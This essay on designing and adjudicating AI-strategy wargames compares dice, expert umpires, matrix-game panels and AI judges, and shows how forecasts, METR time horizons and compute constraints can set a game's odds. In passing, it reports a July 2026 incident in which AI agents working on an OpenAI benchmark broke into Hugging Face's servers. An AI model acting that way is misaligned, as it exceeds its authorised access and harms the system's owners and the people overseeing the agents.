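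The odds in a dice table can look more exact than they are. A project that rolls three dice and needs one success has a 70% chance if a 5 or 6 succeeds, 42% if only a 6 does, and 88% if a 4 or higher does. A designer may have no evidence that favors one of these rules over the others. The odds have to come from forecasts or measurements, and the designer of an analytical game should run it with more than one set of odds to see whether the conclusions change.

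Dice pools also make extreme results too rare. Suppose every success moves a company up one level. A company with six dice advances two levels on average and has a 10% chance of advancing four or more, at least double the average. A company with 30 dice advances ten levels on average, but has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of advancing 20 or more. The more a company invests, the more predictable its research becomes. That may be right for many small improvements that add up, but it makes a single major breakthrough almost impossible.

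The opposite problem arises at the end of a game, when a single roll can decide who wins. In the Intelligence Rising session in which China attacked Alphabet, the company's last attempt failed. Under the rules in the slides, it had a one-in-three chance of success because it had only one die. A 5 or a 6 would have given the same negotiations and attack a very different ending. A facilitator can tell players those odds in the discussion afterward. An analyst can also have the group play on from that roll twice, once with a success and once with a failure, to find out which of the group's conclusions depended on the die.

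## Expert umpires and AI judges

An umpire who rules by judgment can answer any move a player thinks of, because the umpire isn't limited to outcomes that a designer wrote down before the game, as dice are.

Suppose a company's player announces that AI agents will write the training data for the company's next model. An expert umpire judges the move using their knowledge of the field, including what current agents do well, how much data quality matters and whether rivals have already tried this. Agents that write good code can probably write good programming exercises, but the company has no quick way to check what they write about biology. So the umpire narrates a partial success, in which the new model arrives six months early and programs better than any rival model but is no better at science than the old one.

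A pass-or-fail roll can't produce that result, but the result depends entirely on what the umpire believes about agents and data. Another expert might rule that the agents' data made the new model worse, and the players would have no table of outcomes to challenge either ruling with.

### Ruling from a world model

According to Avin and colleagues, facilitators in the free-form years of Intelligence Rising followed AI research and work on AI strategy to keep the "world model" behind their rulings sound. Each turn, the players negotiated and submitted private and public actions, and the facilitator answered with a "world update" describing what had changed.

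In one of these games, held in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and a universal basic income. The New York Times had confirmed that someone had built AGI, and its sources' confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was about to send 10,000 people to a city on Mars. The facilitator had decided how far technology advanced and what each player's actions achieved, so the 17.1% figure was probably one person's guess.

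After each game, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts and asked players to record their disagreements with the rulings. Avin and colleagues consider this step crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. However, it comes too late to correct the game just played. If a facilitator wrongly lets a company reach AGI in the third turn, every later decision is a response to that mistake.

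In The Endgame, only the game master's judgment limited what a team could declare, and players didn't know where the limits were. They couldn't tell, for instance, whether they could build a chip factory in Texas as their action, or whether they could do something else in the same round. Some were unsure whether the team called "the AI" was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing AI models. When the team playing the public launched a coup against the US government, the game ended with the conflict unresolved.

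When a die roll with known odds decides the outcome, a player can judge whether a 91% chance of success is worth committing six researchers to the project. Without known odds, the player has to guess what the game master believes, and may do better by speaking persuasively than by planning well.

One person who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise found the same problem frustrating in each. The player wanted to trust that the game would respond accurately to people's creative strategies, but felt that it depended on quick, ad hoc calls by a game master who was short of time. The AI Futures exercise uses a forecast to set the pace of AI progress, but this evidently didn't remove the problem, because players' schemes still need rulings. The same person thought The Endgame had taught them about as much in roughly a quarter of the time. This is one player's impression,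 but it fits the idea that rough rulings do little harm in a teaching game.

### Making judgment easier to check

A semi-rigid rule can limit how much an umpire's judgment changes the odds. A designer who uses talent dice could let the umpire add or remove one die for circumstances that the rules ignore, such as a recent hire or a strained research team. For a project with three dice that needs one success, the umpire could then only raise the chance of success from 70% to 80% or lower it to 56%. This limit would be too tight for a company whose only data center has just burned down, so the designer might allow larger changes if the umpire explains them to the players before the roll.

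Recording the reasons for rulings helps with any method. A useful record includes the assumptions behind a ruling as well as the result, such as "Agents can do half of this team's work; no rival knows about the project; 30% chance; failed." If another company tries the same thing two turns later, the umpire can look up the earlier ruling and either follow it or explain what has changed. An analyst can also find every result that relied on the assumption about agents and ask what would have happened without it.

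In matrix games, players argue for and against an action before anyone decides its chance of success. In *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020), the British officer Tom Mouat suggests that a panel of experts can decide the result or the odds for technical subjects such as cyberattacks, provided the experts can explain their reasons and say why an action might fail. He argues that role-play predicts the outcomes of conflicts between groups of people better than experts do. An AI game could follow this division by asking experts whether a new training method would work and letting the players decide how governments react.

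For high-level policy games and analytical games, Mouat recommends a method called estimative probability. It works as follows:

1. The player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should succeed. The other players give reasons why it might not.
2. Everyone present chooses a card showing a probability, without discussing it.
3. They all reveal their cards at the same time.
4. The facilitator combines the estimates into one number and may briefly discuss any extreme ones.
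5. Percentage dice decide the result.

People choose in secret so that they don't copy the most senior person in the room. The cards show numbers because people interpret words for probability differently. Mouat points out in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. A project with a single talent die has about that chance, so an umpire who calls it "unlikely" or "possible" will mislead some of the players.

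In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), Epstein describes a later edition of Mouat's guide, which uses the median, or middle estimate, for groups of fewer than about twenty. Suppose five people estimate the chance that a company's plan to automate its research will succeed. Three choose 10%, one chooses 30%, and the company's own player chooses 90%. The median is 10%, but the average is 30%, mainly because of the company's player. Mouat also warns about players "voting for themselves" and suggests that a facilitator may need to stop them from voting on their own actions.

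The median gives little weight to an outlier, even though the person who chose 90% may be the only one who has ever trained a large model. Mouat therefore has the facilitator of an analytical game also record the spread of the estimates, so that an analyst can see that the group disagreed and ask the outlier why.

The cards are also too coarse for rare breakthroughs. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* has cards for 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. A group that thinks a discovery has a 1% chance must call it impossible or make it ten times too likely. A designer who wants breakthroughs to be possible but rare should add cards for 1% and 3%.

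Panels also take time. CSIAC notes that free adjudication is slow for the referees, and that methods based on discussion make it slow for all the participants. At three minutes a vote, the 32 to 48 policy actions in a session of Intelligence Rising would take 96 to 144 minutes. A facilitator could save panels for the few actions that might change who leads.

Independent voting doesn't help if everyone starts with the same mistaken belief. Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, often uses matrix games, but its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) warns that estimative cards can reinforce group-think. Five employees of AI companies may agree closely about the pace of research because they have all read the same forecasts.

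### The same moves under four kinds of judge

Epstein measured how much the choice of method changes a game's results, using 378 scripted player actions from nine games. The games were part of a series run by the Long Game Project, a wargaming consultancy Epstein founded. The scenario was the July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The players were investigators, regulators, companies and others dealing with the aftermath, so most of the actions were not research projects. The adjudication problem is still similar, because a player proposes something with no known outcome and someone has to set its odds.

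In these games, each player states an action's chance of success and lists reasons for and against it. The rulebook turns the stated chance, *p* percent, into a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − *p*) / 5, rounded, + 1

A player who states 60% gets a target of 9, because 12 of the die's 20 faces (60%) show 9 or more. The rulebook then adds a modifier to the roll, equal to the number of reasons for the action minus the number against. The modifier can't exceed 3 in either direction, not counting a further adjustment for the player's resources. Each point normally changes the chance of success by five percentage points.

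In Epstein's example, a player states a 60% chance of success and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and a modifier of 2, so the total of 12 succeeds. Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same action freely, set a target of 12 with no modifier, and the same roll failed. The chance of success was 70% under the rulebook and 45% under Gemini's ruling.

Epstein kept every die roll fixed and ruled on all 378 actions again by different methods. Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them within limits if it gave a written reason. Under the free method, the judge set the target using its own judgment and treated the player's stated odds as just another claim. The judges were Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5. A panel of four AIs from different developers also ruled on the actions. Each used the free method, and the median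 decided. Epstein then had the two single judges rule again to see how often each contradicted itself.

| Method | Actions that succeeded, of 378 | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's | Outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | 0% |
| Semi-rigid, Opus | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Free, Opus | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
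| Free, Gemini | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | Not repeated |

A free judge contradicted itself on about one action in seven. The semi-rigid judges were much more consistent. Keeping the rulebook's target number does not fully explain this, because Opus was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the target on 16% of its semi-rigid rulings and Gemini kept it on 93%. Replacing one judge with the other changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same judge twice, a difference too small to confirm with nine games. This evidence suggests that someone who plans to use an AI umpire should decide how much freedom to give it before choosing a model.

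The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 outcomes became successes and 16 became failures. A designer who compared only success rates would think that the panel and the rulebook judge almost alike, even though a changed outcome could decide the game for the player whose project it affected.

Epstein traced the changes through to the exercise's published findings. The finding that a condition on releasing future AI agents is adopted depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games the first time each judge ruled, and a repeat run overturned it in only one game. The finding that a new generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it held changed every time Epstein repeated a judge's rulings. AI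 strategy games are vulnerable to the same problem, because who builds AGI first may depend on one or two rulings near the end.

The panel gave less warning of unreliable rulings than Mouat's method would suggest. Outcomes differed from the rulebook's almost as often when the members nearly agreed (9%) as when they were far apart (11%). The AIs could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. An umpire who uses an AI panel shouldn't treat close agreement or high confidence as evidence that a ruling is reliable.

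Anyone building a panel should also compare the members' odds rather than their targets, because differing modifiers can make the targets exaggerate a disagreement. On one action, the four AIs set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12, but with their modifiers included, the chances they gave were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%.

Epstein had no correct answers to check the rulings against, so even consistent rulings could still be inaccurate. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it relies on the chances players claim. A player who claims a 95% chance of automating AI research gets a target of 2. The rulebook's bonuses also raised the average chance from the 58.5% players stated to 74.3%. In a research game with four levels, a company that always had a 58.5% chance would complete all four without a failure 12% of the time, compared with 30% at 74.3%. The AI judges also gave higher chances than the players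 did, with averages between 67% and 77%. Only a comparison with human experts could show whether the judges or the players were closer to the truth.

The design has other limits. The actions followed a script, so no player could react to a changed ruling, whereas in a live game one different result might alter everything after it. The judges saw the scenario, the action and their own earlier rulings, but not the whole state of the game, which a human umpire would know. Nobody has repeated the test with human experts, who may be more or less consistent than these AIs.

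### AI game masters

AI umpires already run open-ended games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The CIA has used it in a joint project with In-Q-Tel. Snow Globe uses language models to play characters, advise human players, introduce new events and judge results. Earlier automated wargames mostly limited players to a list of actions, while Snow Globe can respond to any move. Brennan and colleagues call the skill this requires "hallucination with purpose", because the AI must invent unplanned outcomes that still make sense in the game.

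In the project's first jointly designed game, in April 2025, six people worked with AI assistants on a geopolitical crisis. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. All who answered the survey thought their assistants seemed accurate, but the survey results Brennan and colleagues report don't cover the quality of the AI's rulings.

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* applies the idea to the AI race. Five teams play as the US and Chinese governments, two AI companies, and a coalition of Europe and its allies. Each round, every team secretly writes one to three actions in plain language, such as releasing a model openly to undercut a rival. An AI game master considers all the actions together, narrates the results and updates four scores for each team. A human game master would have little time to think about each action, since there can be up to 15 per round.

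If the game master in Contrary Research's game varies as much as Epstein's free judges did, the same actions could produce a different result on a second run. The game would then involve luck, although Contrary Research tells players that it has no dice and no luck. Unlike with dice, players would not be able to see the odds.

An AI umpire makes this variation easier to measure because it can rule on the same action repeatedly without remembering its earlier rulings, as a human would. An analyst could submit an important research project 20 times and report that it succeeded in 13 of the runs. Snow Globe can also play whole games automatically many times to explore the range of possible outcomes.

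Repeating a run doesn't reveal a bias that every run shares. When Brennan and colleagues tried the small model Mistral 7B, the characters it played often favored negotiation even when this didn't fit their assigned personalities. An umpire with the same tendency might let most arms-control talks succeed, and 20 runs would only make the result look more certain. Professional wargamers writing in War on the Rocks welcome many uses of AI in wargames but reject the idea that more technology necessarily makes a game more rigorous.

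### Flexibility and repeatability

Dstl found that when adjudicators have to interpret actions quickly, they may judge similar actions very differently, even within one game. Its solution was a game called Contested, which keeps much of the freedom of a matrix game but gives players a long list of actions. The designers settled each action's chances of success and possible effects in advance, through expert judgment, peer review and playtesting, and put them in a booklet so that adjudicators don't have to invent rulings on the spot. A booklet about AI research would go out of date quickly, however, and the most interesting moves are often ones its writers didn't expect. A practical compromise is to use the booklet for common projects, send unlisted ones to a panel, and add the panel's rulings to the booklet for the next game.

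Stephen Downes-Martin argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that common adjudication methods become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data behind them. He attributes this partly to designers treating adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are the dominant players. AI research is a new problem of this kind. An umpire who believes that progress comes mainly from larger data centers will reward the teams that buy chips, the other teams will learn to copy them, and the game will appear to show that chips decide the race.

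The methods above reduce that power. Limits on adjustments restrict how much an umpire's beliefs can change a result, written reasons expose those beliefs, and a panel makes it harder for one person's view to prevail. The objection also applies to fixed rules, since whoever wrote the table had the same influence before the game began. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin's remedy is to analyze adjudicators' behavior in the same way as players'. After a game about AI, an analyst could compare the odds the umpire gave American and Chinese companies for similar projects. A second expert who doesn't know the original results could then rule again on the few actions that decided the outcome.

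## Setting the odds from forecasts and measurements

Epstein's comparison of judges had no correct answers to check against, so it couldn't show whose odds were more accurate. Research milestones allow a better check, because forecasters have predicted dates for many of them and evaluators measure what each new AI model can do. A designer can base a game's odds on forecasts, measurements or the trend in those measurements, and later compare the odds with what happened.

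### From a forecast to a chance per turn

Forecasters usually state cumulative probabilities, the chance that something happens by a certain date. A game needs the conditional chance per turn instead. Suppose a forecast gives a breakthrough a 20% chance by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance by the end of 2030. If the game reaches the end of 2028 without a breakthrough, 80% of the original probability remains, and a quarter of that falls in the next two years. The chance for the turn is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 25%. If F is the cumulative probability, the general rule is:

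chance this turn = (F at the end − F at the start) / (1 − F at the start)

A designer who used 20% for the first turn and 40% for the second would give the breakthrough a 52% chance by 2030, well above the forecast.

For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%.

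| Period | Chance by the end of the period | Chance in the period, if it hasn't happened before | Chance per two-year turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 20% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 2040–2050 | 40% | 25% | 5.1% |
| 2051–2065 | 60% | 33% | 5.3% |

A designer who forgot to multiply by 0.8 would get 33% instead of 25% for the middle period.

At these odds, a game of six two-year turns that starts in 2027 would produce AGI in only about one session in five. A designer who wants most groups to face AGI has to use a more aggressive forecast or start the game later, and should tell the players which.

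The event in the game also has to match the event in the forecast. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system kept secret wouldn't meet that definition, so a game with secret projects should let AGI arrive somewhat earlier than the table implies.

The forecast also covers the whole world, while a game rolls separately for each company. If there is a 25% chance that at least one of four equally strong companies succeeds, each should get 1 − 0.75^(1/4), or about 7%. Giving each company 25% would raise that chance to 68%.

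### From measured ability to a chance of success

Forecasts suit distant milestones such as AGI. For a specific project, a designer can start from what AI systems can already do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Thomas Kwa of METR ran a game based on this measure in March 2026. Three colleagues, a manager and two researchers, played themselves with their real priorities for two hours. They imagined having AIs with a 200-hour time horizon, which METR expected to exist in 12 to 18 months. In the game, everyone else still had the AIs of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes. The players entered their own work and their agents' work in a shared spreadsheet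 and got through two simulated days.

For tasks with easily checked results, measurements supported fixed odds, and Kwa's rules gave the AIs a 50% chance of completing a 200-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour one. Kwa, as game master, decided the outcome of work that was harder to check. In the game, the AIs could write as well as a new METR employee if they had the relevant context.

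The two points are enough to estimate the odds for other tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of human working time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so each fivefold increase in length divides the odds by the same number. In Kwa's game, the odds fall from 4 to 1 at 40 hours to 1 to 1 at 200 hours. Another fivefold increase brings them to 1 to 4, a 20% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task. For a task of *t* hours, the formula is:

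chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/200)^0.86)

| Human working time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 94% |
| 40 hours (Kwa's rule) | 80% |
| 100 hours | 64% |
| 200 hours (Kwa's rule) | 50% |
| 400 hours | 36% |
| 1,000 hours | 20% |
| 2,000 hours | 12% |

We calculated all of these figures ourselves except the two values from Kwa's rules, and the longest tasks lie far beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used through September 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that people had completed and timed only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The curve's shape is uncertain too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute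 tasks but rises steadily with the logarithm of task time elsewhere.

An AI model with a 50% chance of success is also less likely to succeed on a second attempt if the first fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50% chance on the mixed tasks, a model that has failed once has only a 17% chance of succeeding on a second try. An umpire who lets players roll again at 50% therefore makes retries succeed far too often.

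Players may also try to improve their odds by splitting a long project into short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If a 1,000-hour project really consists of 25 independent 40-hour jobs, the AIs in Kwa's game would complete about 20 of them. If each part depends on the results of the previous one, the umpire should use the odds for the whole project.

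Newer evidence supports Kwa's decision to rule separately on work that is hard to check. METR's update of November 2026 included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of these evaluations useful. A company that asks its AIs to choose a research direction should therefore get worse odds than one that gives them a coding task of the same length.

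Most players in Kwa's exercise estimated that they got 3 to 5 times as much done as they would have with the AIs of February 2026. Kwa warned against giving this number much weight, because the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would finish and the gain would vary between teams. The players only imagined doing the work. They also compared the imagined AIs with AIs that were already useful, so the figure isn't a research multiplier, which compares research with and without AI.

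The exercise also showed why a successful roll shouldn't produce a finished project at once. Kwa sketched a future study that takes about 42 days but needs only about 8 hours of work from AI agents. The rest of the time goes to experiments, collecting data from people, and reviews. An umpire could let a successful AI task finish immediately but make the player wait a turn or more for the experiment that tests the result.

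### From a trend to an expected advance

A designer can use the trend in a measurement to decide how far AI normally advances in a turn. If the time horizon doubles every *D* days, a turn of *d* days multiplies it by 2^(d/D). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

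| Length of turn | Doubling every 210 days | Every 185 days | Every 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1.6 |
| Six months | ×1.8 | ×2.0 | ×2.6 |
| Two years | ×11 | ×15 | ×42 |

The choice of trend makes little difference over three months but almost a fourfold difference over two years, so it matters most in games with long turns.

The trend can also update the odds of success as a game goes on. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours, turns last six months and a company keeps attempting new 200-hour projects. If we assume the same curve as in Kwa's game, the company starts with an 8% chance on each project. Over the next three turns, the chance rises to 17%, 31% and 50% if the horizon doubles every 135 days, but only to 13%, 20% and 30% if it doubles every 210 days.

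The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of their current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 135 days, an error that large would shift every date in a game by about five months.

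The starting level is uncertain, even in the most recent measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

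The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it doesn't rely on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its November 11 newsletter, it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

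On this index, a designer adds points each turn instead of multiplying. At 14 points a year, the leading company gains 3.5 points in a three-month turn and 28 in a two-year turn. If each level of a research track is 14 points above the last, the leader should climb one level a year on average. With three-month turns, a 25% chance of gaining a level each turn gives the same average but lets some companies climb faster by chance.

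The trend may be changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The designer of an analytical game should therefore try both the old pace and double the old pace.

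### How well forecasters have done

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the first results with events. On four AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
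|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A game built on the superforecasters' odds would have made all four advances rare events.

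Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using panels. But the median didn't clearly beat a formula that continued the current trend, and individual forecasters did worse than the formula. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly, so the formula might do less well on sudden breakthroughs. Still, a designer should have a reason for setting odds that depart from the trend.

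Newer panels have done better on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most with some experience in AI, who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the difficult math benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the best model reached about 81%, but only 62% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the result was 82%. They also predicted combined annual revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it reached $30.4 billion. Odds taken from such a panel may therefore work for a model's test scores but leave a company with too little money for its next project.

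Forecasts went out of date quickly in 2026. On January 14, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March 5 she considered that forecast much too conservative. LEAP's experts predicted that the best 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview's result on May 8 was already close to 3.4 hours.

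In 2019 and 2020, the Intelligence Rising designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to realize that progress might be faster than expected, and a shorter timeline also kept the world's politics familiar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report "to our chagrin" that the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. This is the designers' own retrospective judgment, and they don't compare the game's levels with dated events.

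It is safer for designers to widen the range of possible speeds than to always speed up their best estimate. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but progress turned out only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Most of the extra room still belongs on the fast side, because forecasts that missed on AI's abilities have mostly been too low.

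### Scoring and revising the odds

To score a game's odds, a designer needs a list of real milestones with dates and probabilities, written before anyone knows the results. The probabilities should assume that companies and governments behave as expected. The designer can score the odds that applied before anyone made a move, but can't score a session in which China attacks a data center against a world in which it didn't.

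The Brier score measures the error of each probability as the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose a game gave three milestones chances of 25%, 70% and 10%, and only the first two happened. The squared errors are 0.56, 0.09 and 0.01, for an average of 0.22. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

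The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For the Math Olympiad result, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a superforecaster median of 0.111 over two rounds of ForecastBench, a general forecasting test. Scores on different questions aren't directly comparable, because some are much easier than others. A better test is whether the game's odds score better than a simple trend extrapolation on the same milestones.

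A designer also needs many milestones to judge whether the odds are right. If a game gives ten independent milestones a 20% chance each, two should happen on average, but there is still a 12% chance that four or more will. AI milestones are related, since one better model can pass several tests at once, so four surprises in the same month may be evidence of only one mistake.

For the same reason, a new measurement should change the odds only as much as its precision justifies. Suppose a designer is unsure whether the horizon doubles every 210 days or every 135. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach 22 hours after six months on the slow trend and 31 on the fast one. The designer could hardly tell the trends apart using a measurement with an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. After two years, the horizon would be about 130 hours on the slow trend and 510 on the fast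 one, which would be much easier to distinguish if anyone can measure tasks that long.

Reviewing the odds every three months seems reasonable for a game about current AI. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts roughly that often, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them only slightly earlier. A designer should also review the odds as soon as a result passes the level that the game gave only a 20% chance of being reached by the end of the year. Games about the near future need the most attention. Kwa suggested a version with 50-hour AIs to help METR plan its next quarter, but noted that it would have to be run before it went out of date.

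Frequent changes to the odds make sessions harder to compare. The designers of Intelligence Rising made no significant changes to the core rules during the 43 games they analyzed, so groups almost four years apart faced the same technology. An analyst can keep the odds current and the sessions comparable by fixing the odds for each series of games and recording which version each group used. When the odds change, the analyst can replay an old session's research rolls with the new odds to see how much of the difference between groups could come from the revision.

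## Compute, chips and capital as limits on research

Designers set odds using trends from years when the leading companies' computing power grew very fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A designer who relies on those trends assumes that companies will keep getting chips at that pace, which stops being true as soon as a player blockades Taiwan, bombs a data center or runs out of money.

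### Games without a separate compute rule

Avin and colleagues describe the first structured version of Intelligence Rising, which counted research talent but not compute. In the later online version, a single score for research capacity covered researchers, data and compute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples of how teams raised it: Alphabet opened research hubs in Europe and Africa, the US government offered more visas to AI researchers, and China invested in making chips. These actions all raised the same score, although a visa can bring in a researcher within months and a chip factory takes years. With a single score, the game could not represent a company with plenty of researchers but too few chips, which is roughly the position of China's leading AI companies.

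Compute became highly contentious in most games. In about a third of the most recent ones, it was the main factor in China's moves toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded to seize the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. These invasions set American companies back, and China sometimes gained by restarting production. Supply disruptions created mistrust between the teams and tended to slow AI without stopping it. The facilitators decided how much each disruption slowed research, so this finding partly reflects their judgment. Compute mattered so much that the designers eventually gave it a separate mechanic, at a participant's request.

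A game designer who played The Endgame in Berkeley considered its lack of resource limits one of its most obvious gaps. A team playing OpenAI or the United States could do too much in one turn for the simulation to be useful. The designer proposed tracking chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. Five resources are a lot to teach 40 people in a 90-minute game. Tracking only money and chips would still force a team to give something up when it declares that it is putting everything into automating its research.

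### From money to chips to research

A basic compute rule has four steps:

1. A player spends capital on chips.
2. The chips arrive after a fixed number of turns and join the player's stock.
3. Each turn, the player divides the stock among training new models, running experiments, running AI workers and serving customers.
4. The chips that serve customers earn capital for the next order.

The stock follows a simple formula:

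chips next turn = chips now + chips arriving − chips lost

Each use of chips should have its own effect. Training produces the next model, experiments test research ideas, and AI workers add to the research staff. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a player who wants more experiments has to take chips from another use.

A designer can base the starting division of compute on estimates for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. With these proportions, a company with 100 chips would use 50 for customers, 5 for final training runs and 45 for experiments and AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much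 compute companies use to run AI workers for research, so the designer has to guess how to divide the 45 between experiments and AI workers.

Under this rule, a company that moves all its chips to research gives up income it could use to buy more chips. Suppose a company has 40 chips and uses 20 of them to serve customers. Those 20 earn enough each turn to buy 5 more chips, which arrive two turns later and go to research. In a sprint, the company uses all its chips for research for the first two turns, then returns 20 to serving customers.

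| Turn | Research chips, normal | Research chips, sprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 35 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 45 | 35 |
| 7 | 50 | 40 |

The sprint provides more cumulative research compute through turn 6 and less from turn 7 onward, so it makes sense for a company that expects to reach its goal soon. The example favors the sprint because it assumes customers come back after two turns without service.

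### Delays and capital

The right delay depends on what the money buys. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long companies wait at different levels of investment. The last two columns convert these estimates into turns.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Delay in years | Three-month turns | Two-year turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | 0 | 0 |
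| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 | 4–8 | 1 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 | 8–12 | 1–2 |
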